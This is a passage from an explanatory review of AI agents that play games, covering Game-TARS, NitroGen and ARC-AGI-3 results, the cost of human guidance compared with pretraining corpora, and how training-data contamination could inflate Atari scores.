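All the steps in which the player holds a key count together for less than two new actions, however long the hold lasts, so the model has to learn mainly from the moments when the player changes action.

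Game-TARS succeeded about twice as often as the previous best model on Minecraft tasks. In unfamiliar 3D web games, it performed nearly as well as people who were also new to them. But with less than 10 billion tokens of training data, its keyboard and mouse controls did not beat a system that acted on menus and buttons directly. These general controls became an advantage only with much more data from many games.

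NitroGen and Game-TARS each play many games with one set of weights, so they are better evidence for guided generalists than the Atari studies are. But neither shows how much Atari play a pretraining corpus would replace, because NitroGen was tested on ten commercial games and Game-TARS on Minecraft, shooting games, simulators and web games.

### Language and vision models in unfamiliar games

General models can also play games without being trained specifically for them. In October 2025, Game-TARS beat GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet in tests on a first-person shooter, so training on gameplay still gave it an advantage. The three general models are now more than a year old, so the comparison may not hold for newer ones.

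ARC-AGI-3 tests general models on small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the benchmark, reports that when it launched in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, while the leading models at the time scored under 1%.

A model that does well on ARC-AGI-3 may still do poorly at Atari, because ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning, while Atari also demands quick reactions and precise timing. For example, a model might work out the goal of Breakout immediately but still move the paddle too late.

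### Who pays, and what contamination could explain

Human guidance for a single game takes little time, but someone has to provide it again for every new game. At five hours of preference judgements per game, the 26 games of Atari 100k would take 130 hours. A corpus takes far more work to build, but it only has to be built once, and its builders can leave some of the work to others. NitroGen's data came from 818 video makers who had already played the games for their own reasons, while Game-TARS used annotators who recorded their play and thoughts specifically for the dataset.

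These sources also differ in what transfers to other games. A demonstration of Private Eye contains a route through that game, and a reward network trained on Enduro clips is no use in Seaquest. The method for using a manual works in any game that has one, but the yes-or-no answers apply only to the game they describe. A corpus can teach more general things, such as what an enemy looks like or that a locked door needs a key. People can use this kind of knowledge from the first minute of a new game, and Dubey and colleagues found that they rely on it heavily.

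The drawback of a large corpus is *contamination*, where the training data contain the test or something very close to it. Researchers know exactly what help an agent got from human guidance, but often not what help it got from a corpus. Some Atari games are almost 50 years old, and the web is full of manuals, screenshots, videos and strategy guides for Atari games. If a general model plays Pong well on its first attempt, the result may reflect quick learning or earlier exposure to Pong in the training data.

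Leaving a game out of the training data, as Magne and colleagues did, only partly solves the problem, because the data may still include a sequel or a similar game. They also compared tasks in fixed levels, which the network could have memorised, with tasks in levels generated afresh each time, and found no significant difference, which makes simple memorisation a less likely explanation for NitroGen's results. ARC-AGI-3 initially avoids the problem by using new games, but once it is public, developers can study the format and practise on similar games.

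Researchers could apply the method of Dubey and colleagues to Atari by redrawing the objects, swapping the controls and changing the layout, while keeping the game equally hard for an agent without prior knowledge. People would have to play the altered version too, since they also slow down when the pictures change. If a pretrained model lost much more of its advantage than people did, it was probably relying on memory of the original game.
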